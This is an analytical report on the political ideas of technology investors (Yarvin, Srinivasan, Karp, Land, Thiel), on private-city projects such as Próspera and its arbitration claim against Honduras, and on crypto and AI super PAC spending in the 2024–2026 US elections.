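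Even if the locks worked, shareholders and residents would want different things. Suppose a retired couple pay $8,000 a year in tax and use public services that cost $20,000. The shareholders gain $12,000 a year if the couple leave, so threatening to move gives the couple no leverage. A shop can also drop customers who cost more than they spend, but the couple would lose their home and neighbours.

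Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* that Yarvin has stopped insisting on his own safeguards. Yarvin originally said that autocracy might work under special conditions. According to Alexander, Yarvin now uses those arguments to reassure people about Donald Trump, who has met none of the conditions.

Yarvin's complaints about the second Trump administration, which he has never thought went far enough, give some support to this charge. In *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, a New Yorker profile by Ava Kofman, he dismissed its early months as a "vibes coup". Emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* reports that he then gave it a C-minus and complained that its Washington veterans had no plan and no endgame. The Nerd Reich's *Panicked Curtis Yarvin—JD Vance guru—Plans to Flee USA* reports that in October 2025 he wrote that the "second Trump revolution" was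 failing and deserved to fail, and that he had to think about fleeing the country.

That December he called the administration "a tragedy". The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’* reports that he faulted it for not using its early energy to consolidate power and move closer to a one-party system. In 2007 he had called one-party states "gangster states" and the worst form of democracy.

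### Srinivasan's network state

Srinivasan would start with people who already agree with one another and acquire territory later. His 2022 book, The Network State, sets out seven steps.

1. A founder starts an online community around a shared purpose.
2. The members organise so that they can act together, somewhat like a trade union.
3. They meet in person and build an internal economy with cryptocurrency.
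4. They pool money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns.
5. They link these places online into an "archipelago" spread around the world, and members enter with a digital passport.
6. They publish a census of their population, income and property on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to falsify, so that outsiders can check their size.
7. They negotiate recognition from at least one existing government and gradually gain more sovereignty.

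The last step matters most because, without recognition, the community is a private group that owns property in countries it does not govern. Srinivasan accepts this, writing that the community would leave physical crime to the local police until it became a recognised state. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the proposal seriously in *What do I think about network states?* (2022) but asked whether it made sense to tie the idea to blockchains at all.

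The chapter *On Network States* sets out the rules for governing such a place. Members sign a "social smart contract", a digital agreement that gives the administrators limited powers over their accounts and property. If a member misbehaves, the administrators could hold an online trial, freeze the member's deposit and lock him out of every door in the territory for a time. Srinivasan expects robots and drones to take over more police work and wants the state's administrators to have "root access", the kind of total control a system administrator has over a company's computers.

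The founder would hold a lot of power. Srinivasan says founders sometimes need it for hard decisions that lack general support, and he cites the voting stock that lets company founders keep control. A founder may give up some of this power, and members could choose majority voting. But Srinivasan thinks consent makes a government legitimate, whatever its procedures. Under what he calls "100% democracy", everyone living in a place has chosen to move there and can leave. In an earlier text, 1729's *The Network State*, he described the result as "a polity that prizes exit above voice".

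Srinivasan's plan is much less hostile than Yarvin's to the people it would govern. Members join by choice, and the plan allows for votes of no confidence. But the consent is incomplete, because children born in the community never signed anything and adults may find it hard to leave. A member who signed at 25 may have a spouse, a job and a house there by 40, and the administrators who control the doors and deposits can make leaving unpleasant. Srinivasan's protection for members is the private key, a secret number that lets its owner move digital money without anyone's permission. The key protects their savings, but it doesn't help them move a house or a family across a border.

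Srinivasan himself notices a related problem. He compares a network state to the carmaker Ford, whose customers don't care how it is managed because they can buy another car. He concedes that this logic is weaker for a company like Google, which is so hard to avoid that people might want a say in how it is run. The logic is weaker still for a country, which most people find harder to avoid than Google.

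Interest in the idea extends to the larger venture firms. Horowitz discussed it on Srinivasan's podcast, and a16z's summary, *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States*, compares such projects to Shenzhen, where the Chinese government tried out market rules before spreading them. Shenzhen is a good argument for experiments, but it remained part of the Chinese state, which could have ended the experiment at any time.

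### When does exit discipline a ruler?

The more it costs people to leave, the less the threat of leaving restrains their ruler. Suppose moving abroad would cost a family $50,000 in fees and lost earnings, and they expect to stay in the new country for ten years. Their current ruler can charge them nearly $5,000 a year more than a rival would before moving saves them money. If a programmer who works online would lose only $5,000 by moving for the same period, the ruler can overcharge them by less than $500 a year. Competition between governments would therefore protect young, rich and mobile people more than those with sick parents or a small farm.

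People who leave a community also need somewhere to go. Srinivasan's communities would choose their members and could expel them for bad behaviour, so a person expelled from one might be unable to join another.

Hirschman worried that easy exit could weaken voice. If a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children, and the school loses the people most likely to force an improvement. Exit can also strengthen voice. In 1989 the flight of East Germans to the West encouraged those who stayed to protest, as Hirschman later argued. But exit helped those protesters because they also had a voice, which they went on to use to demand free elections.

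Defenders of private government reply that existing democracies don't pass these tests either. The economist Peter Leeson argued that a monopoly owner makes the most profit by extorting tenants in violation of their contracts. Arnold Kling, the economist who wrote the Econlib post, answered in an update that a hotel also has some monopoly power over a guest until the guest checks out. He thought private government would work fine with decent exit rights, and that without them he would have "what I have now".

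Kling is right that most people can't easily leave a democracy, but they can vote against its rulers. In a joint-stock state they would lose that vote, and leaving would be no easier. Wealthy investors and others who can already move would lose much less.

Yarvin offers Singapore and Dubai as evidence that well-run states can do without democracy. Both are rich and orderly, but neither has tradable voting shares or a board that shareholders elect, so their success is weak evidence that his mechanism works. They are also two favourable examples from a long list of undemocratic states. Yarvin would exclude most of the others as gangster states, but excluding them does not explain how an undemocratic state would avoid becoming one.

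### Karp's stronger state

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that the American technology industry grew up working with the government and the military, then wasted its talent on advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. In their view, engineers who have prospered under their country's protection have a duty to help defend it, above all by developing AI weapons, which rivals will build in any case. They criticise the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They also want a stronger sense of national identity, because they doubt that people will defend a country that stands for little beyond markets and personal choice.

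Karp and Zamiska want engineers to serve the nation state, which Srinivasan hopes to outgrow and Yarvin hopes to break into thousands of pieces. Someone who followed Thiel's 2009 advice and moved to a floating town would be avoiding the duty Karp and Zamiska describe. Yet Thiel co-founded Palantir and chairs its board. A person can profit from a strong state while hoping to escape it, but it is difficult to fit both into one political doctrine.

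Karp and Zamiska do not call for an end to elections, and the stronger state they want can still answer to voters. Their programme risks making the state dependent on a few suppliers. They also argue for more of what their own company sells, which is a reason to examine their case for AI weapons carefully but does not prove it wrong.

### Nick Land and the end of human control

The English philosopher Nick Land is the clearest link between the rejection of democracy and the replacement of humans by machines. He praised and expanded Yarvin's theory in his 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave neoreaction its other name. He summed up the joint-stock state as "No voice, free exit", and argued that democratic politicians have a strong incentive to plunder a country before their opponents win the next election.

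The essay contains little about AI. Much of it concerns race, and it ends with biotechnology, particularly a biologist's proposal that small elite groups should rewrite their own genes until they are no longer part of the human species. Land discussed AI in other work. In 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. A year later he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line quoted in d’Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

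The combined argument is that markets drive technology, technology is producing minds that will no longer need people, and democracy slows this down by taxing, regulating and redistributing. Someone who welcomes these minds therefore has a reason to want democracy removed. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land adds that societies are losing the ability to make decisions in time, so "events increasingly just happen".

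Land's argument has the same weakness as Verdon's. If political control is already an illusion, abolishing elections would change nothing, and if it isn't, people can choose to keep that control.

Land also fits badly with the other writers. Yarvin's state exists to serve paying human customers. In 2009, Thiel warned against the notion that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", and Land believes something close to that. In e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, the philosopher Yuk Hui casts Thiel as a king with Yarvin and Land as his knights, but this overstates how much Yarvin and Land agree. Among the investors, Andreessen has praised Land most openly, listing him among the patron saints in his manifesto, though the manifesto keeps humans in charge.

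### Thiel on the Antichrist

In recent talks, Thiel has warned about world government, which he links to the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before the end of history. In four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. People afraid of nuclear war, climate change or AI would then accept a world government with the power to stop dangerous science. According to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as the sort of people he had in mind. He continued to speak on the subject in 2026, including at Aspen in July.

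Leaving aside the theology, this argument extends the case for exit. If one government ruled the whole world, nobody could leave it for a rival. The fear has some basis in the writing of people worried about technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might take extremely intrusive surveillance and much stronger global governance. A government with that much surveillance could also use it to monitor dissidents.

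Most AI regulation does not involve a world government. One country can pass a law that makes companies test their models or report accidents, and repeal it after the next election. Countries have also agreed to nuclear inspections and a ban on chemical weapons without forming a world state. Thiel would need to show why rules on AI would lead to global tyranny when those treaties did not.

His argument also leaves out another route to the same outcome, in which a company or government gains overwhelming power because nobody restrained its use of AI. Douthat put a version of this to him in their 2025 interview, suggesting that an Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology Thiel had invested in. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing.

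## How far have private cities and new jurisdictions got?

No project backed by technology investors has become a sovereign country. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has come closest to governing itself, but Honduras has since repealed the law that allowed it. The other projects have produced a floating cabin, a rented hotel and a small Texas town.

Critics and supporters both tend to confuse special economic zones, company towns and claims to sovereignty. A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different rules, usually lower taxes and customs duties, to attract business. Thousands exist, and the government that creates one can normally close it. In a company town, one employer owns most of the land and housing, but the ordinary law of the country still applies. A claim to sovereignty goes much further, because a sovereign government is subject to no higher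 one. Próspera is a special economic zone with unusually wide powers, and Starbase, Musk's town in Texas, is a company town. Only the seasteaders, Praxis and Srinivasan's network state have aimed at sovereignty.

### How Honduras created Próspera

In 2011 the Honduran Congress changed the constitution to allow "charter cities", an idea from the American economist Paul Romer. He proposed that poor countries set aside empty land and invite a trusted foreign government to help run it under better rules. Romer broke with the project in 2012, after officials signed a deal with a private developer without telling the commission that was supposed to oversee it.

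That October the Supreme Court struck the scheme down as a violation of national sovereignty. In December Congress dismissed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had opposed it. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again to create very similar zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account sympathetic to the zones' opponents, calls the dismissals a technical coup. Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress at the time, later became president of Honduras. An American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and Trump pardoned him in December 2025.

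Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American financier, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, founded the company behind Próspera in 2017. Much of what outsiders know about how Próspera works comes from the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a partisan but detailed pleading in Honduras Próspera Inc.'s lawsuit against Honduras.

### Who makes the rules?

A committee named by the Honduran president supervised the zones and appointed a technical secretary for each, who was the state's highest official there. In June 2018 Brimen proposed a candidate for Próspera. The committee appointed the candidate on 21 August. On 23 August he signed the zone's charter and the committee approved it.

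Under the charter, a nine-member council that includes the technical secretary approves the zone's laws. According to press accounts of the charter, the company chooses four members and a law needs six votes, so the company can block any law but cannot pass one alone. People in the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock have no vote because they live outside the zone.

Everyone who lives or does business in Próspera signs an "agreement of coexistence" with the zone and a contract with its general service provider. The company planned to earn fees from what it calls "governance-as-a-service" and profits from developing and selling land. Property owned by others can join the zone only with the company's consent. The charter limits income tax to 10%, sales tax to 5% and total tax revenue to 7.5% of the zone's output, less than half the share that Honduras collects nationally. This is the closest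 anyone has come to building a government that treats residents as customers. But the charter also guarantees residents free speech and due process, and the zone remained subject to the Honduran state.

Honduran criminal law still applied in the zone. Contract and property disputes went to the Próspera Arbitration Center, which is now suing Honduras alongside its parent company. The zones were also supposed to have special courts. In 2019 company representatives met Supreme Court justices and gave them a list of foreign jurists who could serve as judges. Two years later the Supreme Court set up a special jurisdiction on the English common-law model, which Tercera Información describes as alien to Honduran legal culture.

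The company behind Próspera says it has raised more than $166 million. Coinbase Ventures, the investment arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, invested in January 2025. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) calls the project Peter Thiel's private city, which overstates his role. Brimen runs it, and Thiel's known connection is through Pronomos Capital, a fund he has backed that invests in new cities.

In 2024 the press reported around 2,000 residents, but most of these were e-residents, who can register a business there without living on the island. The company says that the zone has created thousands of jobs and that 40% of Crawfish Rock depends on it. These claims need independent checking because the company is seeking damages.

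### The repeal and the claim against Honduras

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Ten days before the election, the outgoing government had amended an agreement promising the company legal stability. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and began removing the zones from the constitution, but never completed the amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

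The company calls that court "stacked" and points out that earlier rulings upheld the zones three times. But those rulings came after Congress removed the four judges who had objected to the original scheme. Three parties had divided the 2024 court's seats among themselves the year before, so Castro's party did not fill it alone.

The company had already taken Honduras to arbitration in December 2022. A trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic lets foreign investors bring claims at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. The arbitrators can order a government to pay compensation but cannot give a company sovereignty.

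The company's main argument rests on a chain of promises:

1. Under the ZEDE law, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years after any repeal.
2. Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years.
3. The ZEDE law and the American trade agreement both entitle investors to treatment as good as Honduras gives investors from other countries.
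4. So an American company, it argues, is entitled to the 50 years promised to Kuwaitis.

The company first claimed close to $10.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024). Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim* estimates that this was about two-thirds of the country's annual budget. In October 2025 the company cut its claim to $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral damage. Many accounts still use the old figure, including IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). The lower sum would still be about a tenth of the annual budget.

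Honduras replies that the case involves its essential security interests and that Próspera was never properly established under the ZEDE law. It asked the arbitrators to rule on such objections first, which might have ended the case early. They refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), finding that the objections would not end every claim or overlapped too much with the main dispute. They have not yet decided which side is right.

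### Where Próspera stands in late 2026

Nasry Asfura, a conservative from Hernández's party, became president in January 2026. He reversed Castro's decision to leave ICSID, and the renewed membership took effect on 16 August, according to *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026). But his government had not restored the zones by September, when *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described them as "legally void".

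That month Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* that the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with the company. Instead he filed a criminal complaint accusing two people of treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026) in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. It was up to public prosecutors to decide whether to bring charges. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reported that Próspera responded by proposing talks with the state.

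Próspera has nevertheless stayed open. El Mostrador reported in June that it was consolidating its hold on land in Roatán, and the company acknowledges that Honduras has never forced it to stop operating. A legal notice from Próspera warns of expropriation, violence and property damage. Businesses there have working offices, but Honduran courts are not bound to recognise the rules they operate under.

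### The other projects

The other projects have less to show, as the latest public figures, mostly from 2024 and 2025, make clear.

| Project | Money | Land | People living there | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasteading Institute | About $1.7 million from Thiel, plus other gifts | None | None | American non-profit |
| Praxis | About $19 million in early rounds; up to $525 million more if it meets targets | None announced | None; thousands of online members | Private company |
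| Network School | Srinivasan's backing and students' fees | Rented hotel in Malaysia | A few hundred | Private school under Malaysian law |
| Freedom cities | No federal funding | None | None | Proposal |
| Starbase | Paid for largely by SpaceX | About 1.5 square miles | About 500 | Texas municipality |

Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the **Seasteading Institute** in 2008 to promote floating communities outside national control. In 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia for a floating village in a sheltered lagoon, but local opposition grew and the government let the agreement lapse. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner, who were not part of the institute, moved into a small floating cabin off Phuket. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, the couple fled, and the navy towed the cabin away. Thiel had lost much of his early confidence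 in seasteading by 2017, when he told the New York Times that seasteads were "not quite feasible from an engineering perspective".

**Praxis**, which Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan started in 2019, has raised much more money but has no city. Brown travelled to Greenland in 2024 and wrote that he had gone to try to buy it. Greenland's government has repeatedly said the island is not for sale. Trump's choice of Ken Howery as ambassador to Denmark drew attention because Howery co-founded Founders Fund with Thiel. The appointment gives people in Thiel's circle a contact in Copenhagen, but it does not show that Praxis has any prospect of getting land. In 2025 the company promoted a different site, near a space base in California.

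Srinivasan opened the **Network School** in September 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese-built development in Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. Students pay by the month for a room, meals, classes and a gym, and many work online. The school carries out the part of his seven-step plan in which an online community meets in person. It has no territory or recognition of its own, and Malaysia decides who may enter the country.

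Trump proposed **freedom cities** in a 2023 campaign video, promising a contest to design up to ten new cities on federal land. By 2025 a lobbying group that included Próspera's representatives was seeking a law to exempt such cities from some federal approvals, such as those for drug trials and nuclear reactors. Congress passed no such law that year. If it ever does, a later Congress could withdraw the exemptions.

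**Starbase** already exists as a city, and is the least radical of these projects. In May 2025, residents around SpaceX's launch site in Texas voted 212 to 6 to become a city. Most of them worked for the company or were related to someone who did, and a SpaceX vice-president ran unopposed for mayor. The city can tax property and control building within limits set by the state. Each resident has one vote, though many would be voting against their employer if they opposed the mayor. People who use the nearby public beach but live outside the city cannot vote in its elections.

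### Are such zones a good idea?

The best argument for private cities and new jurisdictions is that bad rules keep people poor, and changing the rules for a whole country is slow and risky. A zone lets a government try new rules in a small area first, as in Shenzhen. Próspera's founders prefer to cite Dubai's financial centre, which has its own commercial law. They say it hosts more than 7,700 companies and produces about 6% of the national economy. Próspera has tried looser medical rules, and one company there has developed a gene therapy. Such experiments could benefit patients elsewhere if the companies publish proper trial results.

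Shenzhen and Dubai are hand-picked successes, though. In a 2019 study, the economists Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite data on night-time light to track growth in several hundred zones in emerging countries. They found that growth was hard to sustain.

Opponents object that the neighbours were never asked. Brimen says the company consulted nearby villages and tried to create jobs for them, but he adds that the ZEDE rules did not require this. The company cites a 2022 poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their choice. Most of them cared more about other issues, but they may still have opposed the zones. Opponents had filed more than 50 constitutional challenges to the original scheme.

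The 50-year guarantee is harder to defend than the zone itself. Investors need some protection. If a port costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year, its owners need ten years to recover their money, and Honduras will hold at least two presidential elections in that time. Few people would build the port if either winner could cancel it without paying compensation. But ten years of protection would solve that problem, and a 50-year guarantee would bind the winners of about a dozen elections. The guarantee also undermines the case for experiments, because a government that cannot afford to end an experiment has little use for the results.

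### How much sovereignty has anyone obtained?

None of these projects has obtained sovereignty. Próspera exercised powers that Honduras had delegated to it, and lost its legal basis when Honduran politics changed. Each of the others either depends on permission from an existing government or has no territory. The couple who moved to the sea off Phuket were still within reach of a navy. Supporters of exit wanted to avoid politics, but their projects depend more on politics than an ordinary business does, because the election of a hostile government can end them.

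Próspera's investors retain some power over an unfriendly government through international arbitration. Castro could repeal the law and withdraw Honduras from ICSID, but she could not end a case that had already begun. If the arbitrators award the full $1.63 billion, Honduras will owe almost ten times what the company says it raised.

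## How do they use money and media in elections?

Several of the investors who talk about leaving politics also spend heavily on it. Most of their money goes to super PACs, which can spend without limit but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Musk can also influence elections through the social network X, which he controls. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries together spent about $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Their preferred candidates won nearly all the safe seats where the industries spent money but lost most of the close races in November.

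### Thiel and Musk as individual donors

For the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, Thiel gave about $15 million to a super PAC supporting Vance, who had once worked for one of Thiel's investment firms. He spent at least as much on another former employee, Blake Masters, who ran for the Senate in Arizona. Trump endorsed both men and both won their primaries, but only Vance won the general election. Thiel had backed similar candidates with similar sums, so his money alone cannot explain the results. It probably mattered most in the early months, when Vance was behind in the polls and had few other large donors.

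Musk spent roughly $291 million on the 2024 elections, mostly through his super PAC, America PAC, which paid people to knock on doors for Trump in the swing states. That spring, the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, had decided that super PACs could coordinate door-knocking with campaigns. The $291 million was about 0.1% of Musk's fortune, as if a household worth $200,000 had given $200. Trump won every swing state, but he also gained ground in states where neither side campaigned much, so it is hard to tell how much Musk's spending helped him.

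Musk has had less success since then. In April 2025 he and groups tied to him spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and their candidate lost by ten points. That summer he quarrelled publicly with Trump and threatened to start his own party, but he soon went back to funding Republicans. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting the businessman Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky. Andy Barr, whom the crypto industry supported, won the nomination.

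### The Fairshake method

Fairshake is the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC. Its funders are Andreessen Horowitz and two companies the firm has invested in, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple Labs, according to The Intercept (2026). Fairshake has one arm for Republican races and another for Democratic ones. Its method has four steps.

1. Raise a very large fund early and let everyone know about it.
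2. Spend a lot of it against a few politicians who want strict rules.
3. Spend smaller amounts on candidates in both parties who are likely to win anyway.
4. Leave other politicians to work out what could happen to them.

Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. About $40 million of that went to defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

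Spending money to defeat one politician can influence many others who fear being next. Suppose 50 members of Congress oppose an industry, and defeating each would cost $10 million, or $500 million in total. If the industry spends $10 million to defeat one and half of the others then change their votes, it has dealt with about 25 opponents for a fiftieth of that total. Repeating the threat costs nothing, but it works only while politicians believe that the money can defeat them.

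Fairshake has also kept its allies waiting. In May 2026 it had $165 million and had not said which races it would enter. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that the silence infuriated Republicans, who had delivered major wins for the crypto industry and wanted help in return. Some crypto donors had already lost patience with supporting both parties. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 and nothing in the next cycle. White found that they instead put more than $21 million into a new committee that openly promotes Trump's crypto agenda.

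### Leading the Future copies the method for AI

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in promised funding. The group supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and Karp, also backs the group.

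Leading the Future resembles Fairshake in its structure as well as its funders. It spends on Republicans through American Mission and on Democrats through Think Big. White notes that the crypto and AI committees share operatives. The strategist Josh Vlasto, for example, has worked for both networks.

Leading the Future's announced totals are larger than the sums in its main committee's accounts. The committee reported to the FEC that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and spent $11 million. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Such announcements can include pledges and money held by affiliated groups that do not report to the FEC, so the filings are a better guide to what a super PAC can spend.

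The network's advertisements often have little to do with AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Voters who saw it would have learned very little about what its funders wanted from him. Gober won the nomination.

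### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the governor signed in December 2025. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safely Democratic part of Manhattan where winning the June primary would effectively mean winning the seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him.

A rival network, Public First, spent heavily to support him. It favors stronger safeguards on AI and has substantial backing from Anthropic. One of its leaders is the former congressman Brad Carson, who told the successionist symposium that AI should remain a tool.

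Estimates of the spending for Bores range from $13 million to $19 million, partly because some count only Public First and others add further AI-focused committees. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Public First spent roughly $13 million. This is consistent with *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which counts $21.3 million for the two networks together. The networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, so about 42% of their spending went on Bores.

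Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, came second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

The attacks probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The advertisements against Bores may even have helped him, since they made him nationally known. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), he told the news site Pluribus News that the race had shown that what people saw as a "minor or latent issue" was at the forefront of politics. Ordinary voters may not agree. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen faster than any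 other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

The most important audience for this spending may have been other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal". Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help.

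### The results in November

Both networks spent much less on the general election. Sledge found that by late October only about 5% of the AI committees' direct spending in the 2026 elections had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its network had most recently reported $34 million in the bank. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

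Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In a poll in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. A rival committee that wants tougher AI rules paid for the poll, so the exact share may be unreliable.

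Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a network that wants to stop new laws, because it needs allies in Congress more than it needs to change which party controls Congress. Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that having "a few people who can stop regulation" can be as useful as having people who can pass laws.

The table shows some of the largest and most telling contests, drawn mainly from White's reports after the election.

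| Contest | Industry | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Crypto | More than $64 million against Sherrod Brown and for Jon Husted | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | Crypto | About $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | Crypto | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | AI, both networks | About $8 million against Alex Bores and $13 million for him | Bores lost |
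| South Carolina Senate | AI, Leading the Future | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th district | AI, Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a close general election race in South Carolina. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The loss in Ohio was a much bigger blow to the crypto industry, because it was Brown's defeat in 2024 that had made people fear Fairshake.

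These defeats may reflect a strong national swing towards Democrats rather than a backlash against the donors. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where the industries had spent far less. The Illinois result is better evidence of a problem for the donors, because both sides in that primary were Democrats.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Public First's own record was mixed. It lost its largest race, in Manhattan. It also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign in Alabama, but he lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures in November. It could reasonably claim Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado as a success, though he also had nearly $1 million from a separate committee funded by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally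 that Stan cites.

Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the campaign with just over $20 million, which it can spend on the next one.

### What does a 92% win rate prove?

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%).

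White's figures add up to 84 wins and eight losses in 92 races, while Fairshake claimed 86 wins and seven losses in 93, so they must disagree about at least one result. The reason may be a late count in Michigan's 4th district, which White listed as too close to call on 4 November and as a loss for Fairshake by 13 November. Fairshake's win rate is above 90% by either count.

The win rate drops again if each dollar counts equally instead of each race. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went on candidates who lost. For example, a committee that put $100,000 behind each of 90 certain winners and $60 million behind one loser would win 99% of its races but spend 87% of its money on a defeat.

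These percentages don't measure the effect of the money. A group that backs only favourites will usually have a high success rate, even if its spending changes no results. White found that 32 of the 39 candidates whom a Coinbase-linked group endorsed in 2024 already held their seats.

The 18 close races are a fairer test of whether Fairshake's money had an effect, but its ten wins in them are still weak evidence. If the money had no effect and each race was a coin toss, Fairshake's candidates would win ten or more about 41% of the time. Some of its candidates were underdogs, so ten wins may be a slightly better result than that comparison suggests.

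A defeat doesn't prove that money is useless. Committees spend most where their candidates are in trouble, so large sums and losses often go together. Husted might have lost Ohio by more without the $64 million. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar candidates who did and did not get the money, which is difficult when donors choose candidates carefully.

A win rate would not capture influence through fear, such as when a legislator drops a bill to avoid being targeted as Brown was. The best evidence of that influence would be changes in how politicians vote and which bills they sponsor after a colleague is attacked. The early signs on AI are poor for the donors. Sledge noticed that candidates in the general election were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety.

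### What the accounts leave out

Leading the Future discloses its large donors but much less about whom it pays. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC about Leading the Future's two main arms, Think Big and American Mission. The center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reported that 96.8% of Think Big's spending went to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's went to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses.

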